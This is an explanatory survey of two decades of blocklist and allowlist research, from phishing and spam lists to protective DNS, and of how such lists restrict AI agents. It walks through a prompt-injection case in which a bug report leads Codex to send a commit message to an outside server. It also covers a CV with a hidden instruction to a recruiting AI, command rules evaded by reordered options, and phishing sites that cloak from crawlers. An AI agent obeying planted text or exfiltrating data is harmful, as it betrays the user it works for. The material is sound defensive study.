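# Blocklists and Allowlists: Two Decades of Measurement and What It Means for Restricting AI Agents

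## How blocklists and allowlists work

A system with a blocklist refuses the items on the list and permits everything else, while a system with an allowlist permits only the items on its list. Older papers use the terms "blacklist" and "whitelist", and AI product settings often use "denylist" for a blocklist. Since about 2006, researchers have measured how much these lists catch, how late they catch it and how many innocent sites or users they block, mostly for people browsing the web. Developers now use both kinds of list to restrict AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as opening pages, running commands and calling tools.

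Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent asks to fetch the page with the report, and other software checks the address against a list before the request goes out. OpenAI's guide *Agent internet access* illustrates a danger of such a task with its coding agent, Codex. The bug report contains a command, presented as a way to reproduce the bug, that sends the project's last commit message (the programmer's note on the latest change) to an outside server. Codex runs the command and leaks the note.

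OpenAI's ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains would stop the leak. The list includes github.com, so the agent could read the bug report, but the software would refuse the planted command's request to httpbin.org, which isn't listed. A blocklist of malicious sites would probably permit both requests, because httpbin.org is an ordinary public service for testing web requests and the blocklist's compilers would have little reason to include it.

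Blocklists and allowlists differ in how they treat items that nobody has considered, which on the web means nearly every item. A blocklist lets through anything harmful that its compilers overlooked, while an allowlist refuses anything harmless that they overlooked. Refusing harmless items or users is called over-blocking. Wrong entries cause the opposite errors, but they are usually far rarer than omissions. The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A programmer whose agent cannot download a needed package finds out within minutes and can complain, but a malicious page that gets past a blocklist looks like any other page, so the victim may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever.

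### The life of a blocklist entry

Much of the research is about phishing, which means imitating a trusted site to steal passwords, payment details or other secrets. For example, a criminal might put up a fake PayPal login page at nine in the morning and email the link to thousands of people.

Blocklist operators learn of suspect addresses from users, from the companies that criminals impersonate, and from their own monitoring of spam, web traffic and server configurations. In *PhishTime*, a study of the blocklists built into browsers, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) call this step discovery and distinguish it from detection, the correct classification of an address already discovered. The two steps can fail separately and need different remedies. More reports help when the operator has never seen a page, but may do little when it has visited the page and wrongly judged it harmless.

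Next, the operator verifies that the address hosts phishing content, to avoid listing an innocent site. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, loads the address for this check. Attackers aim much of their evasion at this step, where evasion means anything they do to keep a harmful item off a list or make it look like a permitted one. One common form is cloaking, in which the site shows harmless content or an error message to visitors that look like crawlers, and the false login page to everybody else. Another is redirection, in which the emailed link leads to a different address that forwards the victim to the phishing page. Most operators accept reports only as a bare address, as Oest and colleagues point out, so a person who saw the false page cannot attach a screenshot that would contradict the crawler.

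Oest and colleagues measure coverage and speed. Coverage is the proportion of discovered addresses that the operator lists at any point while they still host phishing content. Speed is the delay between discovery and listing. Both measures start from discovery, so a page that the operator never found does not count against the list. Wider definitions are more useful for comparing many kinds of study. Coverage is then the share of all harmful items that a list contains while they are still harmful, and detection lag is the time from an item's first appearance (or first report, in some studies) to its listing. If the operator discovers the nine o'clock page at 11:00 and lists it at 11:40, the speed by *PhishTime*'s definition is 40 minutes and the detection lag is two hours and 40 minutes.

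A list's operator must decide how broad each entry should be. Criminals often break into a legitimate website and put their page in one of its folders. Blocking the whole domain would also block the legitimate pages, but blocking only the criminals' page lets them generate many folders, each of which the operator must list separately. Email blocklists have the same problem. In *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, Lewis and Sergeant (2012) describe operators who list a whole range of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, because a few addresses in the range have sent spam. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with this if the operator discloses it, and they accept that some legitimate mail will be affected.

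A new entry then has to reach the machines that use the list. Email lists have mostly used the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into IP addresses. A mail server looks up each sender in the list much as it would look up a website. Browsers long kept a local copy of the list instead. According to Google (2024), Chrome refreshed its copy every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites existed for less than ten. Even if Google listed such a site immediately, it would usually be gone before the local copies updated. Google therefore moved Chrome's standard protection to a list on its own servers.

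Google's *Real Time Mode* describes how a browser checks an address against a blocklist. The browser derives several shorter expressions from the address, so that an entry for a whole site can match a page within it, and computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of each. It first looks for these hashes in a local store of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds none, it sends the first four bytes of each hash to Google, receives the full hashes of listed items that begin with those bytes, and shows a warning if one is identical to a hash it computed. If it finds one in the store, or if the connection fails, it checks its local list of threats instead. It then contacts the server only when a local entry matches, as Google's *Local List Mode* specifies. When the connection fails, the browser therefore relies on an older list, and a page missing from that list opens as usual.

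Operators also have to remove entries, because IP addresses pass to new owners and the owners of hijacked sites clean them up. Lewis and Sergeant advise that most listings should expire unless the reason for them persists, and report that some automated lists make more errors as time passes since the last detection. They ask operators to answer removal requests within two days and require an answer within seven, except in disputes that the operator has declared closed. Operators with fast detection can remove any entry on request, because they will catch a repeat offender almost immediately. The guidance also covers how to shut down a list. Some operators did so by listing the entire internet, and a mail server that still consulted such a list could reject every message.

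### Matching keys and the place of the check

The matching key is the feature that a list compares with its entries. It can be an IP address, as in the email lists, but this works badly for web services whose addresses change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on clusters of servers, therefore uses host names.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a setup in which an agent can reach only the name directory, an internal gateway and a short list of named hosts, typically just the one that serves the language model.

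Lists that control web access usually match on the domain. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule for example.com does not cover api.example.com, which needs its own rule. A list can also match a full web address, which can block one phishing page on a hijacked site without blocking the rest of the site. Some systems also match on the type of request. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes rules that combine host, path and request type, because a host that supplies necessary software may also hold the solution to the training task.

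For agents, the key can also be a tool's name, such as the "navigate" tool of a browser-control program, or the text of a command. Text is an unreliable key because the same command can be written in different ways. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation of command rules for Codex, gives the example of a rule for commands that begin with `gh pr view`, which display a proposed code change. The rule does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Such a mismatch on an allowlist leads to a refusal or a request for approval, but on a blocklist it allows the forbidden action. Anthropic warns that a rule forbidding a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

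The information available to a check depends on where it runs. A check in the browser can use the full URL but covers only what that browser opens. A check at the DNS lookup, when a program requests the IP address for a domain name, covers every program that uses the same DNS resolver. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) studies services of this kind, which return a wrong answer or none when a program looks up a listed name. These services receive only the domain name, so they cannot distinguish between pages on the same site. A program that already has the IP address can also avoid the check by skipping the lookup.

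A network proxy, a relay through which all outgoing traffic must pass, is harder to avoid. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under tight restrictions, sends all traffic through a proxy that allows only a fixed list of 205 domains. A firewall rule rejects any traffic that tries to bypass the proxy, including traffic from programs that the agent's commands start. Before each agent begins work, automatic probes try to get out by raw IP address, by unusual ports and through nested command shells.

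The program that runs the agent's commands can also do the check. It receives each command or tool name before running it, and it enforces the rules whatever the model decides. But if the rules restrict only the tool for fetching pages, an agent with command-line access can still reach any address with a download command such as `curl`. Anthropic therefore recommends combining command rules with a network restriction, and OpenAI's network rules for Codex also apply to scripts and programs that a command starts.

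### Four outcomes of a check

An item is either harmful or harmless, and the system either refuses or permits it. The counts below come from an invented example in which a blocklist and an allowlist each screen the same 10,000 web addresses, 100 of them harmful.

| Outcome | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful address, refused | 80 | 99 |
| Harmful address, permitted | 20 | 1 |
| Harmless address, refused | 99 | 8,900 |
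| Harmless address, permitted | 9,801 | 1,000 |

The blocklist's coverage is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent. Its false-block rate, the share of harmless addresses that it blocks, is 99 / (99 + 9,801), or 1 percent. Even at that rate, 99 of the 179 blocked addresses are harmless, because harmless addresses far outnumber harmful ones.

The allowlist stops 99 percent of the harmful addresses and has a false-block rate of 8,900 / 9,900, about 90 percent. Most of those refusals would bother nobody. If an agent's work requires 400 of the harmless addresses and 380 of them are on the allowlist, the allowlist wrongly blocks 20, or 5 percent of what the agent needs. An allowlist's false-block rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless items the researchers counted. Coverage also depends on what is counted. If the 20 harmful addresses that the blocklist missed drew half of all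 the victims, coverage would be 80 percent by address and 50 percent by victim.

### Agents and the three-way gate

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an AI agent as a system that plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The lack of oversight matters because an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, which can include prompt injection, text an attacker has placed there to make the agent follow their instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

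A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no firm internal boundary between instructions and the material it is asked to read, and David C argues in a post that developers may never fully fix this. He advises against relying on a blocklist of suspicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds. Allowlists of destinations, commands and tools are safeguards of this kind.

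The harm in the GitHub case was exfiltration, which means sending private data to a destination its owner did not approve. A list of bad sites is poorly suited to preventing this. It is harmless to visit httpbin.org but not to send someone else's private data there, so whether the site belongs on a list depends on what data the agent has and whom it is acting for.

Many agents combine the two lists. The software blocks actions on the blocklist, carries out actions on the allowlist, and sends the user an approval request for anything else. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) gives a sample configuration that forbids pastebin.com (a site for posting text publicly), permits the company's own domains, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

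Rules can conflict, so the gate needs an order of precedence. Codex applies the strictest matching rule. It also splits simple chains of commands before applying the rules, so permission for `git add` does not extend to a command that adds files and then deletes the whole disk. Claude Code checks for prohibitions first, then for rules that require it to ask the user, then for permissions, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad prohibition.

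The user's answer can also change the lists. For many actions, Claude Code offers to stop asking about similar ones, and it saves a new permission if the user accepts. How the gate treats unlisted items depends on the user. It works as a blocklist if they approve every request and as an allowlist if they decline every request.

### Ways of studying the lists

Researchers have studied blocklists and allowlists in several ways. Some studies compare blocklists with one another, which shows what one list lacks and another has, but not what they all miss. In others, researchers set up harmless imitations of phishing sites, report them and time the response. Because they created the pages, they know exactly when each one appeared. Researchers also use records of real attacks and their victims to estimate how much damage occurs before a listing. Other studies count the innocent sites and users that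 lists block, or examine allowlists in use. For AI agents, the evidence comes from product documentation, data on what users approve, and tests in which agents work under a list's restrictions.

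## What comparing lists with one another shows about coverage

Researchers can look for gaps in a blocklist by comparing it with other blocklists. They download many lists daily or hourly for months and count the shared entries. Where possible, they also compare the lists with an independently collected record of harmful traffic. Most of these studies find little overlap, even among lists described as tracking the same kind of threat. It is less clear how much we can infer about coverage from this.

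### The overlap argument

Suppose that 1,000 phishing sites are live and that lists A and B each contain 100 of them. If the compilers work independently, A should contain about 10 percent of B's entries, just as it contains 10 percent of all phishing sites, so the lists would share about 10 entries. A researcher who sees only the lists can reverse the calculation. If 10 of B's 100 entries are also on A, then A's estimated coverage is 10 percent, and the estimated total number of sites is 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000.

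Biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied the method to two major collections of phishing reports.

The estimate that A misses 90 percent of sites assumes that the two lists are independent. Without that assumption, the example shows only that the lists together contain 190 sites, so A covers at most 100 / 190, or 53 percent. Missing at least 47 percent is still a large gap.

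Real compilers often find the same conspicuous items. Suppose criminals advertise 100 of the 1,000 sites in mass emails, and each list contains 80 of those and nothing else. The lists would share about 64 entries, and the calculation would put A's coverage at 80 percent when it is 8 percent. The calculation underestimates coverage if the compilers look in different places, for example in different countries. Weaver and Collins knew that phishing reports may favor certain kinds of site. They grouped related phishing attempts into scams and estimated the population in blocks of network addresses instead of counting single web addresses.

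Low overlap between lists is evidence of poor coverage only to the extent that the lists are meant to cover the same kinds of threat. If one lists phishing pages and another lists servers that control infected computers, they could share nothing even if both were complete.

### Spam lists at a university

Checking lists against an independent record of harmful traffic avoids much of the guesswork in comparing them with one another. In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008) checked four spam lists against the mail arriving at a university network of more than 7,000 machines. Over about ten days in June 2008, they captured 1,074,508 delivered emails and looked up the senders' IP addresses in each list. They used the spam filter SpamAssassin to identify which messages were spam. On four hand-sorted mailboxes, the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.6 percent of the legitimate messages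 and missed 4 to 6 percent of the spam.

SpamCop missed 35 percent of the spam, Spamhaus 36 percent, SORBS 65 percent and NJABL 98 percent.

These lists overlapped heavily, unlike most lists in later studies. Spamhaus caught 64 percent of the spam, and SpamCop caught most of the same messages, equal to 57 percent of all the spam. A researcher with only these two figures would have estimated SpamCop's coverage at 57 / 64, or 89 percent, but SpamCop actually caught 65 percent. About 21 percent of the spam came from addresses on none of the three larger lists.

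Operators of spam lists commonly find senders through spamtraps, unused email addresses that only a spammer would write to. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the operators' traps were too similar. The senders that every list missed were also hard to notice. Of the 67,442 such senders outside the university, most were active on the network for just one second, and only 100 sent the university 20 or more spam messages. The operators apparently detected the same persistent spammers and missed the same short-lived ones, so the overlap between their lists would make coverage look better than it was.

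### Comparisons of dozens of lists

Metcalf and Spring, of Carnegie Mellon University, worked on a much larger scale but had no independent record of attacks. *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* (2015) uses lists they collected from January 2012 to June 2014. In the last 15 months they had 18 lists of domains and 67 of IP addresses. Of 30.8 million domains, 96 percent appeared on only one list, as did 82 percent of 121.9 million IP addresses.

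One list contained 24.1 million of those domains and so accounts for much of the 96 percent, but overlap was also low among the other lists. The published counts imply that at least 82 percent of the 6.7 million domains not on that list were on only one list. The share would be 82 percent if no other list contained any of the large list's domains, and higher if any did.

Metcalf and Spring also tested whether the lists were tracking the same criminals through different entries. One list might contain half of the malicious sites on a server and another list the other half. They took 11 lists of IP addresses and replaced each address with all the domains hosted there. This produced 212 million domains, 77 percent of which still traced back to a single list. They found only one clear case of two lists that went from barely overlapping to overlapping almost completely.

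They attribute the pattern to three differences between lists: what malicious behavior the compilers look for, how they detect it, and where on the internet they watch from. Because compilers keep their methods secret, an outsider can't hold two of these constant to study the third. The data therefore fit two accounts: each list might miss most of what it is meant to contain, or each might have a narrow scope and cover it well.

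In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) reduced this ambiguity by sorting lists by purpose before comparing them. They studied "threat feeds", regularly updated lists that security teams subscribe to, from December 2017 to July 2018. Their 47 feeds of IP addresses fell into six categories, including spam, malware servers and scanning, in which a machine tries many addresses in search of weak targets. The scanning feeds ranged in size from about 1,600 addresses to about 426,000.

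Overlap remained low even among feeds in the same category. In the spam, malware, botnet (networks of hijacked computers) and exploit categories, over 97 percent of addresses appeared in only one feed of their category. The figure was 88 percent for password-guessing attacks and 73 percent for scanning. Data from 2016 showed similar results. Eight feeds of file fingerprints, which identify malicious programs, also had little in common. The largest had 944,257 fingerprints and shared almost none with the other seven. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in definition remain within a category, since "scanner" can mean a machine that looks for open ports or one that probes for known vulnerabilities.

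Li and colleagues also compared the scanning feeds with an independent record from a network telescope at the University of California, San Diego. A network telescope is a large block of mostly unused IP addresses, in this case more than 16 million. Hardly anyone has a good reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. They counted an address as a scanner if it contacted 25 of the telescope's addresses on the same port within five minutes. In three months they found 20.7 million scanners, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7 percent of them.

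The 1.7 percent figure probably makes the feeds look worse than they are, because about 13 million of the scanners contacted fewer than 1,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, and many of those may have mattered little. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000, though, the feeds' combined coverage was only about 10 percent. Someone who looked only at the overlap between feeds would have expected higher coverage. In 29 of 72 comparisons between two scanning feeds, more than 10 percent of one feed's entries were also in the other, although all the feeds combined covered less than 2 percent of scanners. As with the spam lists, the compilers seem to have found many of the same conspicuous machines.

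Accuracy, the share of entries that belong on a list, was harder to measure, and Li and colleagues could only look for entries that were almost certainly wrong. In 33 of the 47 feeds, they found addresses that internet traffic could not have reached at the time. These addresses made up more than 1 percent of the entries in 13 feeds. In one of those, a spam feed, they made up 79 percent, and its compilers probably included them on purpose. A few feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub or Dropbox. Larger feeds were not consistently more accurate or faster.

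### Paid lists and their buyers

Most of these lists were free or cheap, but security companies sell others for hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, usually under licenses that prevent researchers from studying them. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, gained access because one of them was an intern at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. They kept the analysis on the organization's premises and did not name either vendor in the published study.

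Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups, often under different names. The researchers matched the names using a public directory. For these groups, the average overlap between the vendors was 2.8 percent for IP addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent, for IP addresses. The researchers treated entries as valid for 360 days, which gave the vendors plenty of time to list the same ones. They also compared the vendors with four free lists containing 187,996 addresses, and only 13 entries matched either vendor's.

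Different definitions of "threat" are unlikely to explain the small overlap, since both vendors were supposed to be listing the equipment of the same groups. A less damaging explanation is that vendors learn a lot from their own customers' networks, and a group may use different servers against different victims. Each vendor could then protect its own customers fairly well even though the two lists have little in common. Even so, a buyer who expects one vendor to know most of a group's servers is probably mistaken.

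Bouwman and colleagues also found that when both vendors listed an entry, the slower one added it more than a month after the other on average. This average comes from 44 entries, of which the first vendor listed 16 earlier and the second 28. The sample is also unusual because both vendors eventually found every entry in it. The delay is a reason to doubt that vendors are fast, but the sample is too small and unusual to give an estimate of detection lag.

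The researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid lists, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, and found that they worried little about gaps in coverage. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert. Half mentioned coverage, but they mostly meant whether the vendor reported on threats relevant to their organization, not whether its list of addresses was complete. The manager of one internet provider's security team said that a paid source had negative value because analysts wasted time on its false alarms. Few buyers tested what they bought, but one bank's team did. After an attack by an advanced group, it asked four vendors what they knew and compared the answers with its own evidence. Two vendors were right, one was wrong and one had nothing.

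The buyers wanted to save their analysts' time, so they preferred short, carefully chosen lists to long ones. Their vendors therefore have little reason to add doubtful entries. A developer who reuses such a list to restrict an AI agent would also get fewer false alarms but more omissions.

### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, checked six free lists against traffic at an Italian service provider and a northern European university. They counted a machine as a scanner if it contacted at least 128 unused addresses in one day, excluding ordinary web traffic to avoid counting search engines. The best list, from the Stratosphere project, contained 50.5 percent of the scanners at the provider but only 14.6 percent at the university, so a list's coverage appears to depend on the network where it is used.

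Three of the other lists contained almost no scanners at either site. At least one of them, Feodo Tracker, lists only certain kinds of malware, so its near-zero score is not a failure. Differences in what lists are meant to include therefore complicate comparisons with traffic as well as comparisons between lists.

The scanning results don't apply directly to AI agents, because a list of scanners covers machines that contact a network from outside, not the destinations an agent tries to reach. Tests of protective DNS services are more relevant to agents.

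For *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024), Nettersheim, Arlt and Rademacher submitted 1,206,803 domains to the protective services of Quad9, Cloudflare and Cisco over two days in December 2023. Quad9 blocked 3,395 of them, Cloudflare 2,229 and Cisco 472. Together, the services blocked 5,784 distinct domains, of which only seven were blocked by all three.

The researchers gathered the domains by crawling popular websites and recording everything the pages loaded, including advertisements. They didn't establish which domains were harmful, so their test measures disagreement between the services rather than coverage. Cisco's low count could mean that it missed many harmful domains or that it wrongly blocked fewer harmless ones. The researchers suspect that the services have different policies and block cautiously, since one advertising domain can serve both harmless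 and malicious material.

Plonka and colleagues checked three free lists from June 2025 against a week of DNS answers recorded from real users' traffic at a network serving hundreds of research and educational institutions. All three lists had 665 domains in common. Two of them, the HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feed and a malware list from a university in Toulouse, shared 55,451 domains, but neither shared more than about 2,000 with the third, a list of phishing and scam domains from Open Threat Exchange.

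Users had looked up 1.79 million different names. The HaGeZi list matched 2,907 of these, the Toulouse list 236 and the Open Threat Exchange list 27, and no name matched all three. Switching from HaGeZi to Open Threat Exchange would have blocked about 99% fewer names, although both lists are supposed to contain only threats. The researchers attribute this partly to the curators' different ideas of a threat. For example, one curator kept blocking a popular domain that another deliberately left open. Again, nobody independently checked the names, so the study can't show how many of the 2,907 were dangerous or how many dangerous names all three lists missed.

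### What the counts leave out

No study of this kind has a complete record of harmful items to compare the lists with. *Assessing usefulness of blacklists without the ground truth* notes that no set of lists is known to include every malicious domain. Researchers instead compare the lists with another detector, such as a spam filter or a network telescope, but these also have gaps. The San Diego telescope recorded 85 percent of the addresses in the scanning feeds. The other 15 percent were either wrong entries or scanners that the telescope missed despite monitoring 16 million addresses, and there isn't enough data to tell which. If the other detector finds mainly conspicuous attacks, as the lists do, the measured coverage will be too high.

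Overlap also ignores timing. Metcalf and Spring counted a domain as shared if it appeared on two lists at any point during the 15 months, even if one compiler added it long after the other. The later entry may have come too late to protect anyone, so coverage of items that are still harmful is likely to be lower than overlap suggests.

Counting entries gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much harm it causes. The DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the Internet* points out that a single phishing attack may use one web address or many millions of randomly generated ones, all leading to the same site. A list could contain almost all of those millions and still miss a hundred other attacks. Results can also depend on whether a study counts senders or messages, though neither count measures how many people lost money. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, SpamCop missed 35 percent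 of spam messages but 40 percent of the addresses that sent them, while SORBS missed 65 percent of the messages but 59 percent of the addresses.

### Whether merging lists closes the gaps

If every list contains items that the others lack, network defenders have a reason to use them all. Metcalf and Spring advise them to obtain and evaluate as many as practical. A merged list covers at least as much as any of its parts, but the gain varies a great deal.

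| Harmful traffic | Best single list | Three lists merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam messages at a university, 2008 | 65% | 79% |
| Scanners at a service provider, 2023 | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Scanners at a university, 2023 | 14.6% | 14.7% |

The lists that Deri and Fusco compared had few entries in common, so merging them added many addresses. Surprisingly, the merged list contained almost none of the scanners that visited the two networks beyond those already on the Stratosphere list. Low overlap shows that a second list will add entries, but finding out whether those entries would have stopped anything requires comparing them with traffic.

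Larger combinations of lists have also left gaps. *Paint it Black* (Kührer, Rossow and Holz, 2014) examined 15 public malware lists and four from antivirus companies. It concluded that even all the lists combined were insufficient, according to the blog post *Domain Blocklist Ecosystem* (2015). *BotScan* (2026) searched the internet for machines that were helping to run botnets and found 382 live addresses. Of these, 300 (79 percent) had been flagged by at least one company on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of dozens of security companies, which left 82 unflagged. URLhaus, a free list of malware addresses, had 267 (70 percent), and IBM's X-Force service classed only 80 as malicious.

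That 79 percent also depends on a generous rule that flags a domain if even one company suspects it. When Nettersheim and colleagues applied the same rule to their domains from popular websites, it flagged 8.8 percent of them, while the three DNS services combined flagged about 0.5 percent. Some of the domains flagged under the rule were surely harmless, and a merged list collects the mistakes of all its sources. Requiring more agreement reduces the mistakes but loses much of the coverage. Deri and Fusco looked up 500 scanners from the service provider in AbuseIPDB, a database of reported addresses, and found 98 percent of them. When they counted only addresses the database rated as malicious with full confidence, the figure fell to 25 percent.

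Merging lists also adds less coverage if the sources copy one another. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about attacks. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked the coalition to see whether collaboration on that scale improved coverage. They found that the coalition mostly aggregated what industry sources had already published.

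## Experiments with fresh and planted phishing sites

By choosing a limited set of phishing sites to test, researchers can find out when each site first appeared and how many of them every list missed, which comparisons between lists cannot show. Some researchers collect phishing sites within minutes of the first report and check them against the lists repeatedly. Others plant harmless imitations, so they know exactly when each site appeared. They can also plant two batches that differ in one feature and measure how much that feature delays a listing.

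### Early tests of browser tools

The first tests used real phishing sites. *Phinding Phish* (Zhang, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reports 2006 tests of ten popular tools that warned users about suspected phishing. The tests used 200 verified phishing addresses from two sources and 516 legitimate addresses. Only one tool consistently recognized more than 90 percent of the phishing addresses, and it also flagged 42 percent of the legitimate ones. Among the other nine, only one recognized more than 60 percent of the phishing addresses from both sources. The scores also changed with the age of the addresses, so a tool's catch rate depended heavily on the sample.

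In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009), Sheng, Wardman and colleagues controlled for age by testing 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old. Most tools caught fewer than 20 percent of them at first. Twelve hours later, the lists contained between 47 and 83 percent. None of the tools raised a false alarm on 13,458 legitimate addresses. Both the delay and the lack of false alarms probably arose because operators verified each site before listing it, which takes time but prevents most mistakes.

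### PhishFarm

Some phishing sites may have stayed off the lists for so long because they turned away the organizations that compile the lists. Many criminals build their sites from phishing kits, which are ready-made software packages. Doupé's *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk about a series of phishing studies, describes 2,300 files from such kits. The files contain 340,000 different rules for turning visitors away, and the criminals used these rules heavily against security organizations.

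In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) tested whether such filters work. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,380 harmless imitations of its site, each on a new .com domain, and reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing organizations. After a preliminary test in 2017, the full test in July 2018 used 1,980 sites and five of the organizations. Each organization received reports of 396 sites, 66 for each of six configurations. One configuration admitted every visitor. The other five each admitted only one group: phones, desktop computers in the United States, desktop computers elsewhere, visitors that did not look like known crawlers, or browsers that ran the page's JavaScript code.

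Cloaking more than halved a site's chance of being blocked, according to the results in Doupé's talk:

| Result | Without cloaking | With cloaking |
|---|---:|---:|
| A crawler received the phishing page | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked the site | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Mean time to blocking | 126 min | 238 min |

Cloaking reduced blocking partly because some crawlers never received the phishing page. Even among sites where a crawler did receive it, browsers blocked about 37 percent of the cloaked sites and 51 percent of the uncloaked ones, assuming that they blocked only such sites. Several organizations may visit the same site, and the crawler that receives the phishing page may not belong to the organization that decides whether to blocklist the site.

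No browser blocked any of the phone-only sites. Google never listed the sites that admitted only American desktops. Filtering out known crawlers helped sites avoid blocking mainly in the first 12 hours.

The researchers also found a fault unrelated to cloaking. Phone browsers that relied on Google's list detected no phishing sites between mid-2017 and late 2018, according to Naked Security's *Google-protected mobile browsers were open to phishing for over a year*.

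PhishFarm's coverage figures are low partly because the researchers reported each site to only one organization. A site could stay unblocked because a blocklist's operator never learned of it, even if that operator would have immediately recognized it as phishing.

### How phishing sites escape the check

*PhishTime* used an improved version of the same software, but studied how lists respond once their operators have heard of a site. Oest and colleagues began in January 2019 by following 4,393 real phishing addresses aimed at PayPal's customers. They reported any that were not yet listed and discarded those that were listed within about two hours. That left 183, of which 96 went offline without appearing on a list.

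The researchers then worked out how the 183 sites had escaped. Most combined several methods. At least 146 used cloaking, 177 used redirection, and at least 42 shared a domain with another phishing site. Of the 96 sites that no list ever caught, eight showed the fake login page only after the visitor acted like a person, for example by pressing a button.

Cloaking works because the crawler and the victim visit separately, and the blocklist operator sees only what the crawler received. If the site can distinguish the two visits by network address, location or device, it shows the crawler an error message, and the operator has no grounds to list it. (A site can single out an AI agent in the same way.) Operators respond by varying how their crawlers appear. On the planted sites in *PhishTime*, cloaking blocked a smaller share of crawler requests as the days passed.

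Criminals still rely heavily on filters that turn away unwanted visitors. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes 126 kits with identical sets of files for this purpose, although 284 kits had no evasion at all. Most kits blocked certain research institutions known for scanning the web, so academic crawlers may see fewer phishing pages than victims do. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that 18 of 71 live addresses opened normally for people but turned away simple automated checkers.

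When a phishing email links to a redirect, a blocklist operator who lists only the emailed address leaves the phishing page reachable through other links, and a criminal can easily generate many of them. The redirecting site can also filter visitors, which gives the criminal two chances to turn a crawler away.

Criminals can reuse a domain because narrow blocklist entries leave the rest of a hijacked site unblocked. The blocklist operator has to find and verify each new phishing page, which gives the criminal some time even if the page isn't hidden.

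Some phishing pages look harmless until the visitor solves a puzzle, presses a button or moves the mouse. People do these things without much thought, but an ordinary crawler only loads the page, so it finds nothing wrong. Disguising the crawler's address or location does not help, because these pages don't check them.

### What PhishTime measured

Oest and colleagues reproduced these methods on 2,862 planted sites in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. They launched the sites in batches of 54, and the batches within an experiment differed in at most one feature. The researchers registered the domains six months in advance and built their names from random English words, so that neither the age nor the name would look suspicious. The sites served a harmless page to the researchers' monitoring computers, so that checking for warnings would not alert the browser makers.

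For the main experiments, the researchers reported every site to several organizations at once, including Google and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects and shares phishing reports. Forty virtual computers then checked, at least every ten minutes for a week, whether desktop browsers showed a warning.

Google's list, called Safe Browsing, protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox. On desktop computers it performed as follows:

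| Planted sites | Listed within a week | Median time to listing |
|---|---:|---:|
| No evasion | 92.9% | 57 min |
| Cloaking that admits only phones | 100% | 55 min |
| Redirection through a link shortener | 86.1% | 2 h 58 min |
| Redirection with crawler filtering | 84.3% | 2 h 43 min |
| The same, on a reused domain | 95.4% | 2 h 17 min |
| Page that waits for human behavior | 0% | none listed |

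The percentages and medians are averages over the rounds, and the times are measured from the researchers' report. SmartScreen, Microsoft's list, covered 93.2 percent of the sites that used no evasion but took nearly three hours. Opera's list was as fast as Google's but covered only 60.5 percent.

Redirection roughly tripled the delay, but its effect on coverage is less certain because of a failure in the September 2019 round. Google's coverage of sites without evasion fell to 64.8 percent in that round, compared with at least 98 percent in every other round. The researchers traced the drop mainly to a fault in PayPal's phishing detection, which had stopped sending crawlers to most of the sites reported to it. The redirection figures are averages over four rounds, while the figure for sites without evasion is an average over six, so the September 2019 round lowers the redirection figures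 more.

Google caught a larger share of phishing sites on reused domains than on the first use of the same domains, and listed them somewhat faster. But only 4.3 percent of the sites were blocked as soon as they went up, even though browsers had already blocked many other pages on those domains. Criminals could therefore save the cost of a new domain and still expect about two hours without a warning. SmartScreen did worse on reused domains, where its coverage of redirected sites with crawler filtering fell from 86.6 to 67.3 percent.

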